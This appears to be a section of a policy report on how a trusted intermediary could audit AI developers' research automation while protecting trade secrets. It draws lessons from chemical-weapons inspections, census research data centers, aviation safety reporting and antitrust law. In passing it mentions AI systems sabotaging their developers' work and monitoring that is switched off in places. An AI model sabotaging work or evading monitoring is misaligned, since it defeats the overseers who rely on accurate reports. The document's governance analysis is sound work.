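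Before leaving, the inspectors show the company a draft of their report. The company can point out errors and suggest changes to protect business secrets. Officials also check that the inspectors' hard drives are blank. Anthropic's right to redact METR's assessment served a similar purpose to the company's review, but an inspected company can only propose changes. There should also be fewer secrets to remove, because the report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. But these reports aren't public, so a company has less reason to fight over the wording.

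### An instrument that shows one answer

Inspectors sometimes test a sample to check that a plant isn't making an undeclared listed chemical. A full analysis could also reveal the company's ingredients and by-products, which might let a competitor work out the process, so inspectors use software that "blinds" the instrument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US government bulletin for companies, explains how this works.

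Where possible, a plant employee takes the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors divide it into eight parts, two of them for analysis on site. A gas chromatograph separates the substances in the sample by how fast they travel along a tube. A mass spectrometer then breaks up each substance's molecules and records the masses of the fragments, which form a distinctive pattern. A program called AMDIS compares these patterns with the OPCW's library. It treats a match above 80% as an identification and displays only the compound that the inspectors were looking for.

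The inspectors and their hosts agree on the target chemicals beforehand. The instrument can detect them at concentrations of 1 to 10 parts per million, but it can't measure how much is there.

The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a summary from its laboratory dating from about 2014, acknowledges the drawbacks of blinding. Blinding can keep chemists from fully working out what is in a sample. The library held data on about 5,000 chemicals, and a weapon missing from it would produce no match. Lists also go out of date. The treaty's members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning. A false match may be worse, because a country could be wrongly accused of making weapons.

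If the result on site is unclear, at least two outside laboratories can test the remaining parts of the sample. But American law forbids sending samples from American plants out of the country. In 2006 the only two approved American laboratories were the Army's and Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory, so the American government would in effect have been checking itself.

The laboratory summary also reports that inspectors take samples on only eight to ten missions a year. Most industry inspections therefore rely on records and on what the inspectors can see.

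### Files, leaks and a commission without cases

The OPCW (2017) sorts the confidential information it receives into three grades, according to the harm that disclosure could do. "Restricted" information could be prejudicial to a state, a company or the treaty, "Protected" information could do substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" information would do serious damage. Inspection reports are often Protected, and process diagrams and customer lists are often Highly Protected. Staff may see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to notice that is irrelevant to compliance.

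A company that suspects a leak has fairly weak remedies. The OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its staff, although its Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. A Confidentiality Commission of twenty people nominated by member states hears disputes over breaches, but only between states or between a state and the OPCW, so a company would have to persuade its government to take up the case. The Commission can't impose a solution unless two disputing states have agreed to binding arbitration.

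The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the Commission to resolve a dispute in its first nineteen years. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) introduced another mock case for members to practise on. The lack of disputes after so many inspections is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that no secrets have leaked, because a company may never learn where a competitor got an idea, and governments may prefer to settle complaints quietly.

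The best-documented breach concerned the OPCW's 2018 investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and involved no company secrets. In 2019, an inspector's dissenting assessment appeared on an outside group's website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors had committed serious breaches. One had given university professors a USB drive of Highly Protected files. The investigators couldn't establish who had put the assessment online.

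Whelan (2026), an inspector whom the OPCW had sanctioned over Douma, recounts that an international employment tribunal later ordered the organisation to reverse its decision. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) reports that the judges awarded him 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process, and that they did not consider whether he was right about Douma.

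An AI intermediary could easily have a similar dispute if a staff member thought a published conclusion was too favorable to the company. That person would have a motive to leak and could plausibly call the leak whistleblowing. The intermediary would need a way for staff to record their dissent, as well as disciplinary rules that could withstand an appeal.

Governments also leak confidential information. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes how Russia's foreign minister quoted at a news conference from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury samples. Any plan to give several governments the full findings on AI companies has to allow for such leaks.

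### Why chemical companies helped and drug companies resisted

The chemical industry helped write the treaty's inspection rules. Companies advised the negotiators during the 1980s, met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and opened plants for trial inspections. They had reputations to protect, because Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with materials from Western suppliers. Inspections also looked likely whether or not companies helped, and companies that took part could argue for procedures that didn't halt production or reveal confidential processes. American producers also had a financial reason to lobby for the United States to ratify the treaty, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that don't join.

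Industry advice needs the most scrutiny where it concerns thresholds. Under the Schedule 3 rule, a plant can make 190 tonnes a year of phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, without being open to routine inspection. The rule is defensible, since phosgene has large civilian uses and inspectors can't visit every plant. But an AI company that helped set a reporting threshold might well suggest one just above its own figures.

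The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to deter cheats. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), consider a stronger treaty unlikely in the near term, but argue that any future attempt will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

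Stronger promises of secrecy would probably not have saved the protocol, because the draft's confidentiality clauses already closely followed the chemical treaty's. Inspectors would have had a harder question to answer than under the chemical treaty, because a fermenter that grows vaccines can also grow anthrax, and research laboratories have good reasons to keep dangerous microbes. Measuring quantities would not have resolved this, since a large culture can grow from a small vial. Inspectors would have had to judge a company's intentions, which would have required extensive access. Biological samples are also riskier to hand over than chemical ones, because a few cells of a valuable production strain may be enough to grow more of it.

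Concern about business secrets may not have been decisive, however. The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work, and European countries that also had large drug industries were willing to continue with the draft.

### Which AI questions are narrow enough

Some questions about AI companies resemble the chemists' question. "Did agents use more than half of last quarter's experimental chip-hours?" has a yes-or-no answer once everyone agrees on what counts as an agent's job. The intermediary could run a program that reads Larkfield's job log and displays only the answer. This method would suit sensitive figures, such as how a company distributes its compute.

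Developers should help write the definitions, because they know where their logs can be misread. They could explain, for example, how to count an experiment that an agent designed and a person launched. But the intermediary should make the final decision, and should fix the definitions before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a company could try several definitions and choose the most flattering one.

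Measuring how much AI has sped up research is closer to the biologists' problem, because there is no library of known patterns to compare the evidence with. Kwa's estimate rested on rough assumptions about how research gets done. To improve on them, an intermediary has to talk to researchers, read about failed experiments and follow up on things that nobody thought to list.

The chemical rules would hinder audits of AI developers. They stop inspectors from recording irrelevant observations, which makes sense when everyone knows in advance what is relevant. Auditors at an AI company may not know this in advance, and their most informative observation might be a researcher's remark over lunch that nobody has checked the agents' experiment plans for months.

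## Government research data centers for confidential statistics

The US government's research data centers mainly limit what researchers can take out, whereas the chemical inspectors' rules limit what an inspector may look at. An approved researcher can spend years exploring the confidential records of thousands of companies, but an official must check every number before it leaves the building.

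The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, mostly at universities. *Changes in Federal Data Access* (New York City Independent Budget Office, 2025) counts 37 of them, the first of which opened in Boston in 1994. Economists use them for questions that published tables can't answer, such as how pay changes when workers move to another industry. The Census Bureau runs the centers with its partner institutions and acts as the intermediary between outside researchers and the data holders, mainly the companies and households that answer its surveys. The researchers in effect join the bureau's staff for a single project.

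### From proposal to result

A researcher first discusses the project with a center's administrator. The Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require the project to fit the bureau's mandate, be feasible and be likely to benefit the bureau's own programs. *Census Bureau Data* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the wait for approval at 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if outside bodies such as state governments have to agree.

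The researcher then needs Special Sworn Status, which involves a background investigation, fingerprinting and an oath to protect the data for life. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for this. They can submit the paperwork only after the project is approved, so someone with a new question might wait six to nine months before seeing any data.

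Most of the daily rules are in *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026). The terminals in the room have no hard drives and connect to the bureau's servers, where the data stay. Researchers can't use the internet, bring in laptops or memory sticks, or open the door to a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Some projects qualify for remote access. Researchers may use only the datasets approved for their project, and casually browsing the data is illegal.

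Anything a researcher wants to take out, including handwritten notes, must first pass *output review*, a check that it doesn't reveal confidential data. The researcher submits the results, a memo explaining them, and statistics showing how many companies contribute to each figure and how much of it comes from the largest ones. A disclosure officer and a center administrator review the request, which typically takes at least six weeks. Until they approve it, the researcher can't describe the results to a co-author, even in casual conversation. A faster process is available to researchers who only need to report whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

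The reviewers look for leaks and don't certify that the research is correct. But researchers must leave their programs and a record of every step from the original data to the result, so that another sworn researcher can repeat the work. If an AI intermediary did the same, disputes would be easier to settle, because a second team could rerun the analysis on the same records without the company having to publish anything.

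### The law behind the oath

Title 13 of the US Code, the main census law, lets the Census Bureau use the data only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups. The bureau can't use a company's answers to decide anything about that company, such as whether to investigate it. It also can't publish figures that identify a company, or show individual reports to anyone who hasn't taken the oath.

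The maximum penalty for wrongful disclosure is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. (The statute itself still gives the fine as $5,000. The bureau applies a higher limit from general criminal law, which the Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes as possibly superseding it.)

A second law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA), applies similar rules across the federal statistical agencies. It covers data that an agency collects under a promise to use them only for statistics. The agency can't release the data in identifiable form for regulation, law enforcement or any other non-statistical purpose without the respondent's informed consent. The maximum penalty is again five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

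The Census Bureau also has lesser penalties for researchers who release a result without permission, even if reviewers would have approved it. Its handbook prescribes a suspension for the first offence, usually with a warning letter to the researcher's dean or head of department. The second offence brings a one-year ban on new projects, and the third brings a lifetime ban. Two breaches within twelve months can close a center, which gives colleagues a reason to watch one another. Chemical inspectors, whose secrecy agreements eventually lapse, face much weaker deterrents.

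### The Five Safes

Statisticians often describe such arrangements using the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It divides data protection into five controls. The table applies them to the American centers and to OpenSAFELY, an English system for research on patients' health records.

| Control | Question | US research data centers | OpenSAFELY |
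|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Statistical purpose, with a benefit to the bureau | Approved health research |
| Safe people | Can we trust the researchers? | Background check and oath | Training and a signed agreement |
| Safe settings | Could someone copy the data? | Secure room or approved remote access | Code runs where the records are kept |
| Safe data | How much can the researchers see? | Detailed individual records | Dummy records only |
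| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Review before release | Review before release |

The controls can partly substitute for one another. The American centers show researchers detailed records, so they need a tightly controlled room and a strict oath. OpenSAFELY hides the records, so what a researcher might remember is less of a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* explains that OpenSAFELY users write their code on dummy data and submit it to run on the real records, and only aggregate results leave the system. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code, so anyone can see what questions researchers asked.

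An AI intermediary could use the English method for questions with agreed definitions, such as what share of Larkfield's experimental chip-hours went to agents. Larkfield could supply a fake job log in the right format, and the intermediary could write its program without seeing records of real experiments. The American method seems better for open-ended questions, such as why agents' experiments have suddenly become more expensive, because fake data wouldn't reveal unexpected patterns in the real experiments.

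The Federation's memo proposes a similar system for data held by private education companies, in which experts would approve each program before it runs. An AI developer would probably want to approve the programs itself. It can fairly ask to check that the code doesn't copy its secrets, but it shouldn't be able to reject a program because it dislikes the research question.

### How a total gives away a company's figure

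A total can reveal a company's figure even if no company is named. Suppose three firms have sales of 60, 37 and 3, and the bureau publishes the total of 100. The second firm can subtract its own 37 and estimate its larger rival's sales at 63, which is only 5% too high.

The *p-percent rule* is meant to catch this. The bureau can publish a total only if

total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of the largest

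The left side is the smaller firms' combined contribution, which is also the error in the second firm's estimate. It is 3 in this example, but if p is 10 it must be at least 6, so the bureau has to withhold the total.

Firms with sales of 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4 also have a total of 100, but this total passes because the three smallest contribute 20 and the rule requires only 5. The second firm would estimate the leader's sales at 70, which is 40% too high. Any smaller firm's estimate would be further off, because the firm would have less to subtract.

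The bureau also uses the (n,k) rule, which blocks a total if the n largest firms contribute more than k% of it. With n = 2 and k = 90, the rule blocks the three-firm total, where the two largest firms contribute 97%, and allows the five-firm total, where they contribute 80%.

These values of p, n and k are only illustrations, because the bureau keeps some of its real thresholds secret. A firm that knew them could estimate a competitor's figures more closely. Suppose the second-largest firm has sales of 37 and sees a published total of 100. It can work out that the leader has at most 63. If it also knows that p is 10, it can infer that the smaller firms together have at least a tenth as much as the leader, so the leader can't have more than 63 ÷ 1.1, or about 57.

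The p-percent rule assumes that firms don't collude. In the five-firm example, the firms with 30, 10 and 6 could pool their figures and estimate the leader's figure at 54, which is within 8% of the true value.

Reviewers also have to consider what they released earlier. If five AI developers have an average capital share of 78%, and a later report gives an average of 75% for four of them, the fifth must have a share of 5 × 78 − 4 × 75 = 90%. Either average might look harmless alone. The bureau therefore keeps a running record of each project's output, so researchers can't avoid scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones.

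### Totals for a handful of AI developers

The rules matter most in industries with few firms, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. Suppose agents at Larkfield used 120 million chip-hours on experiments last quarter, and agents at four rivals used 60, 12, 5 and 3 million. Under a 10% rule, the three smallest companies must together contribute at least 10% of Larkfield's figure, or 12 million. They contribute 20 million, so the intermediary can publish the total of 200 million.

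A week later, the third company announces its 12 million in a blog post. The second company can now subtract 60 and 12 from the total and estimate Larkfield's figure at 128 million, less than 7% too high. The total would no longer pass the test, but the intermediary can't take it back. AI developers like to publish selected figures about themselves, so the intermediary would need a rule for this. It could require participants to give notice before they publish a figure that goes into a total, or it could treat every company's figure as public when it applies the test, though that would block nearly everything.

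Coarser ranges are the simplest remedy. If the intermediary reported only that the total was between 150 and 250 million, the second company would learn little about Larkfield. But the total could rise by two-thirds without leaving the range, and the public would want to know about an increase of that size in one quarter.

Another option is to release the data after a delay. A year-old compute figure is much less useful to a rival, although it may still reveal something about strategy. It is also much less useful to a government that wants warning of a sudden acceleration.

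The intermediary could instead add noise, meaning small random changes, for example by multiplying each company's figure by a secret factor, here either 0.9 or 1.1. For the firms with 60, 37 and 3, the published total could then be from 90 to 110. If the second firm subtracted its own 37, its estimate of the leader's figure could be from 53 to 73. The changes would mostly cancel out across thousands of firms, but they may not across three or five. A developer could also dismiss an unwelcome total as an artefact of the noise.

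The least bad arrangement would probably be to report ranges for the most sensitive figures and exact totals for the rest. Some questions could be answered usefully without any figures, such as whether agents used more than half of experimental compute at every leading developer. However, a "yes" would reveal that each developer's share was above half.

### Two broken promises

Census confidentiality has failed even without a rogue employee. In 1942 the Census Bureau used the 1940 census to give the US Army tables of where Japanese Americans lived, some down to the city block. The tables named nobody, but they helped the army plan the removal of whole communities to camps. An output review that checked only whether individuals could be identified would have approved many of the tables.

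The same year, Congress weakened the confidentiality law through the Second War Powers Act. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson revealed this in 2007. A statutory promise of confidentiality is stronger than a contract, but a legislature can suspend it in a crisis, and the people it protected may not find out for decades.

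The second failure concerned companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the company's own copies of its census forms. St. Regis refused, relying on the government's assurance that nobody could use the forms for taxation, investigation or regulation. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that the law restricted what the Census Bureau could do with the forms but didn't protect copies that companies kept. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the government should keep its word.

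The ruling gave companies a reason to keep no copies or to answer vaguely. Congress changed the law in 1962, and under Title 13 the copies of census forms that companies keep are now immune from legal process and cannot be used as evidence without the company's consent. The protection is sensibly limited to the census form and does not cover the ordinary business records behind it, so a competition regulator can still demand the sales ledgers.

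AI developers face the same problem. If Larkfield fills in a detailed return on AI R&D automation for an intermediary, someone suing Larkfield might ask a court for the copy. A confidentiality contract between Larkfield and the intermediary wouldn't necessarily stop the court from ordering the copy's release. The 1962 law would be a good model for a statute that protected the return but still let regulators obtain the job logs.

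Confidentiality can also stop people from checking the intermediary. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to give local governments the Census Bureau's address lists, which they wanted to use to challenge its count of their residents. The decision followed from the law, but it left those governments with less evidence they could use to show the count was wrong.

### The centers and public trust in 2025 and 2026

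The legal protections for these data are still in place, but the agencies that produce the data have had a difficult two years. In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that she had manipulated the numbers. The New York City Independent Budget Office found that by December researchers at the centers could no longer get data from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agencies responsible for education statistics and the national drug-use survey, along with the tax service's statistics division, had stopped accepting new proposals.

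In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to official statistics. Under the order, the bureau should preferably publish coarser figures, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. Bureau officials said that noise alters statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that accuracy now takes priority, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026).

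The concern is reasonable, but statisticians disputed both the order's motive and its method. Leaked planning documents presented the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity from the census. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, point out that the order moves protection back towards the standards of 1980, which the bureau had shown to be inadequate by simulating attacks on published data. In August the bureau indefinitely delayed new results from its largest household survey. Research from the centers is exempt from the ban, and Jarosz and colleagues expect demand for the centers to rise as public data become less detailed.

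The episode most relevant to AI began on 18 August, when the bureau posted *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026). The report matched a commercial list of voters with immigration, tax-number and Social Security records. It counted a voter as a noncitizen if a federal record indicated that status and no record showed citizenship by election day. It found about 24,000 such voters and about 128 million citizens.

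Outside experts doubted the matching. The list had no Social Security numbers, and a wrong result for one voter in 5,300 would be enough to produce all 24,000. In NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), an unnamed bureau employee said career staff hadn't done the analysis, and that the team included people affiliated with a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The bureau had bought the voter list to improve its surveys. Richer notes in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* (2026) that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes.

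The executive director of the American Statistical Association called on the bureau to withdraw the report, arguing that it broke the ban on non-statistical use and lacked the measures of uncertainty that the bureau's own standards require. The bureau has some defence on the first point, since tables by state describe groups. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer, because the report's conclusion depends on the error rate being very low, and the report contains no estimate of that rate.

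Yet the report had passed output review. It carries an approval number, rounds its counts and hides any below 15. The review had presumably checked that nobody could identify an individual voter, which would not show whether the analysis was sound or its purpose proper. An AI intermediary would need someone else to check both.

Georgia's secretary of state, a Republican, asked for the identities of the 400 noncitizens said to have voted in his state, where a 2024 audit had found fewer than a dozen. Title 13 probably prevents the bureau from identifying them, so the state faces an accusation based on records it can't examine. An AI developer could face a similar problem if an intermediary combined the developer's records with a cloud provider's and reported that the developer had hidden a cluster. The developer should at least be able to see the evidence about it, with other companies' secrets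 removed.

Polling suggests that trust in a government intermediary can depend heavily on who governs. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44% of American adults have at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The poll can't separate the effects of particular scandals from party loyalty, but the quality of the statistics is unlikely to explain such large swings in opposite directions. A federal data center for AI might lose the trust of much of its audience each time the president changes. A bipartisan board whose members serve fixed terms could help, although a fixed term didn't protect the labour commissioner from being fired.

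### What would work for AI developers

Personal criminal liability would transfer well to AI auditing. An evaluator who works with several rival developers could take an oath like the researchers', and each company would know that the evaluator could go to prison for a leak. This needs a statute, because a private contract can't create a crime. The statute should also let evaluators report serious dangers to a designated official. Otherwise, an evaluator who discovered that a company was concealing sabotage by its own AI might reasonably keep quiet.

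Companies would also answer more freely if the law limited the use of their answers to statistics, so that the answers couldn't become evidence against them. But Title 13 is too restrictive for some AI questions. The Census Bureau describes whole industries, whereas governments may need to know whether a single developer has automated most of its research. An AI law could restrict survey answers and compute returns to statistical uses, and use separate inspections for questions about individual companies. The inspectors would then have to gather their own evidence, as the Federal Trade Commission has had to since 1962.

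Output review would be better than letting the company delete passages from a report. At the research data centers, a reviewer, rather than the researcher or the companies in the data, decides what can be published, applying rules set before anyone knew the result. Reviewers at an AI intermediary could do the same for totals and averages, and could publish how many passages they had removed and under which rule. Descriptions of research methods would still require judgement, because numerical tests such as the p-percent rule don't apply to them.

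The centers' data are also more complete than a voluntary AI scheme's would be. American companies must answer the economic census, and the bureau uses tax records to help establish which businesses exist. One small manufacturer's refusal barely changes the national total, whereas the AI scheme's reported total would fall from 200 million chip-hours to 80 million if Larkfield stayed out. A developer with something to hide about automation would have a strong reason to stay out, although airlines do pool safety data voluntarily.

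Delays are a problem mainly for new questions. A researcher at a center may spend most of a year on approval and output review before publishing anything, and an AI developer might have replaced its models by then. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes a national jobs estimate on the first Friday of every month, because it settled the questions and format long ago. An AI intermediary could publish a few fixed measures of automation each quarter in the same way, while sworn researchers worked more slowly on what those measures didn't explain.

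## Airline safety data held by NASA and MITRE

The law can't easily make pilots admit to mistakes that nobody else noticed, so American aviation gets such admissions mainly by promising not to punish people for them. NASA collects reports from individual pilots and other staff, while MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, pools data from competing airlines.

### Why pilots report to NASA

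On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

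The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States, and it can fine pilots and suspend their licences. It set up a reporting programme in 1975 but, according to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA account, soon saw that people wouldn't trust one run by the body that could punish them. The FAA then asked NASA, which studied human error in aviation and had no enforcement powers, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

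AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, reports that the offer of immunity caused a "significant bureaucratic battle". It also points out that the rules name NASA as the recipient of the reports, rather than just a third party outside the FAA. Naming NASA was shrewd because it stops the FAA from quietly moving the reports to a more compliant contractor.

Anyone who works in aviation can file a report with NASA. The form has a strip for the sender's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. An analyst who knows the relevant kind of work removes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA may not disclose their identities to the FAA, which is also barred from requesting them. Analysts then merge reports of the same event and put a selection in a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts whoever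 can fix it.

The FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence, but it can still investigate the same event using radar recordings or a witness. It normally waives the fine or suspension for a violation if the pilot reported the event within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

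NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. It can't order anyone to respond to an alert. Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded that 130 alerts in the system's first quarter brought 108 replies and led to action on 70. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

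### What competing airlines give MITRE

The airlines' data pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in 2007 with seven airlines. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The National Business Aviation Association says the pool covers more than 99% of US air carrier operations.

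Airlines mainly contribute reports from their own staff and readings from flight recorders. Staff file the reports under a separate voluntary programme. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials decides whether to accept each report, and the airline can't discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted one. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime or deliberate falsification. The flight recorder readings now cover more than 32 million flights. MITRE adds public and government data, such as radar tracks and weather.

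Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can open it. MITRE removes identities from the data and shows each airline its own figures beside an industry norm. An airline might learn, for example, that its crews get warnings about terrain on 9 flights in 10,000 when the norm is 5. This would alert the airline to a problem without revealing which of its rivals were doing better.

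The main guarantee is that nobody may use the data to punish anyone. An executive board with members from airlines, unions, manufacturers and government has traditionally authorised each ASIAS analysis. This gives the data holders a large say in which questions the intermediary may ask, whereas the Census Bureau gives companies no such say over research that uses their answers. Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is now responsible for protecting participants' trust.

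The pool has had some good results. At Denver, MITRE's analysis of collision risk between planes approaching two neighbouring runways led in 2022 to a new approach path that keeps them further apart. The long fall in airline deaths, however, began before ASIAS could have affected it. In 2007, the year the pool opened, the industry's safety team had already reported an 83% drop in the fatal accident rate.

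### The near misses already on file

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about 278 feet above the Potomac River, just short of Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB found that several databases already held evidence of the danger.

| Source | Period | Encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport | Monthly average |
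|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | Close calls, as judged by the pilot | 1.5 |
| NASA's public database | 1988–2024 | Close calls, as judged by the reporter | Less than 0.1 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | Near misses | 0 |
| Radar | 2021–2024 | Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Radar, two helicopter routes only | 2018–2025 | Within 500 feet | 5.6 |

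The table shows why voluntary reports can't yield rates. A rate requires a count of all the events, whereas the number of reports also depends on how many people noticed an event and filed. If reports doubled, near misses might have doubled, or an airline might have encouraged reporting. Radar can supply a rate, such as the 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport (15,214 of 944,179) that involved a helicopter within the wider distance. But radar can't show which encounters were dangerous, because many pilots had agreed to keep clear of the other aircraft by sight.

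In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB's chairwoman told Congress that ASIAS had access to radar data on close encounters between aircraft but didn't actively monitor them. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close". Its software flagged 874 encounters around DCA for review over three years, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near collision.

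MITRE's analysts had looked mainly at alarms from the cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They noticed some risk farther up and down the river. But the system doesn't issue those commands below 900 feet, and about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record its milder warnings. As a result, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 alarms per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. An AI intermediary could make the same mistake if it compared companies' counts of blocked sabotage attempts without checking where each company's monitoring was switched off.

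Access to the data was also poor. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, waited three to six months for pooled data and couldn't see the radar-based figures. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know that about half of the flights on the relevant stretch of river had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one that did find out changed its procedures.

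Confidentiality explains only part of this. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, and FAA managers, who had access to most of the data, didn't act. But the data pool's rules made it harder for anyone else to intervene. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB could ask ASIAS only for data about specific airline accidents, so an investigator who suspected a problem in 2024 would have had no accident to cite. The NTSB also needed the ASIAS board's approval for each request and for anything it wanted to publish.

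The NTSB wants the FAA to define "close encounter" and publish a database of these events. This would make the radar counts public while keeping pilots' accounts confidential. A similar division seems sensible for AI, with public counts from automatic logs and confidential reports from staff.

Voluntary programmes are also easy to stop. In 2008 American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed because the company and the pilots' union couldn't agree on protection from discipline. Delta and Comair had lost theirs in similar disputes. An AI developer could likewise withdraw from a data pool during a dispute, perhaps when its data would be most useful.

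### When rivals share data through a third party

Airlines can compare terrain warnings without revealing much about their fares, but AI developers would have to pool figures on compute and research speed, which are close to what they compete on. Such an exchange can break US antitrust law, because companies that know one another's output or plans may find it easier to stop competing.

Using an intermediary doesn't by itself make it legal for competitors to share data. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses turkey producers of sharing confidential data through Agri Stats, a benchmarking service, and using it to cut supply and raise prices. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March 2026. It took no position on whether the producers had done this, but opposed part of their legal argument. Agri Stats resembles ASIAS in form,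 since both take in rivals' data and return benchmarks.

Companies used to have a fairly clear rule for exchanging data. Faegre Drinker's *DOJ Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Statements* lists the conditions of the old "safety zone", within which the government would not normally challenge an exchange. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each result had to combine figures from at least five participants, none supplying more than 25% of the total. The government wrote the rule for health care, but Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* notes that other industries widely relied on it.

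The five hypothetical AI developers would have failed this test. Larkfield's agents used 120 million of the 200 million chip-hours, or 60%, and the second company's used 30%. Leaving Larkfield out wouldn't help, since only four companies would remain. Yet the same total passed the statisticians' 10% rule for protecting company figures, so an intermediary would have to check both. (An exchange outside the safety zone wasn't necessarily illegal. It just lacked the government's assurance.)

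The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, calling the old statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that they did so partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). For now, courts generally weigh an information exchange's likely harm to competition against its benefits, case by case. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned exchange.

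### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Antitrust became a much bigger topic for AI companies in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that an agreed slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

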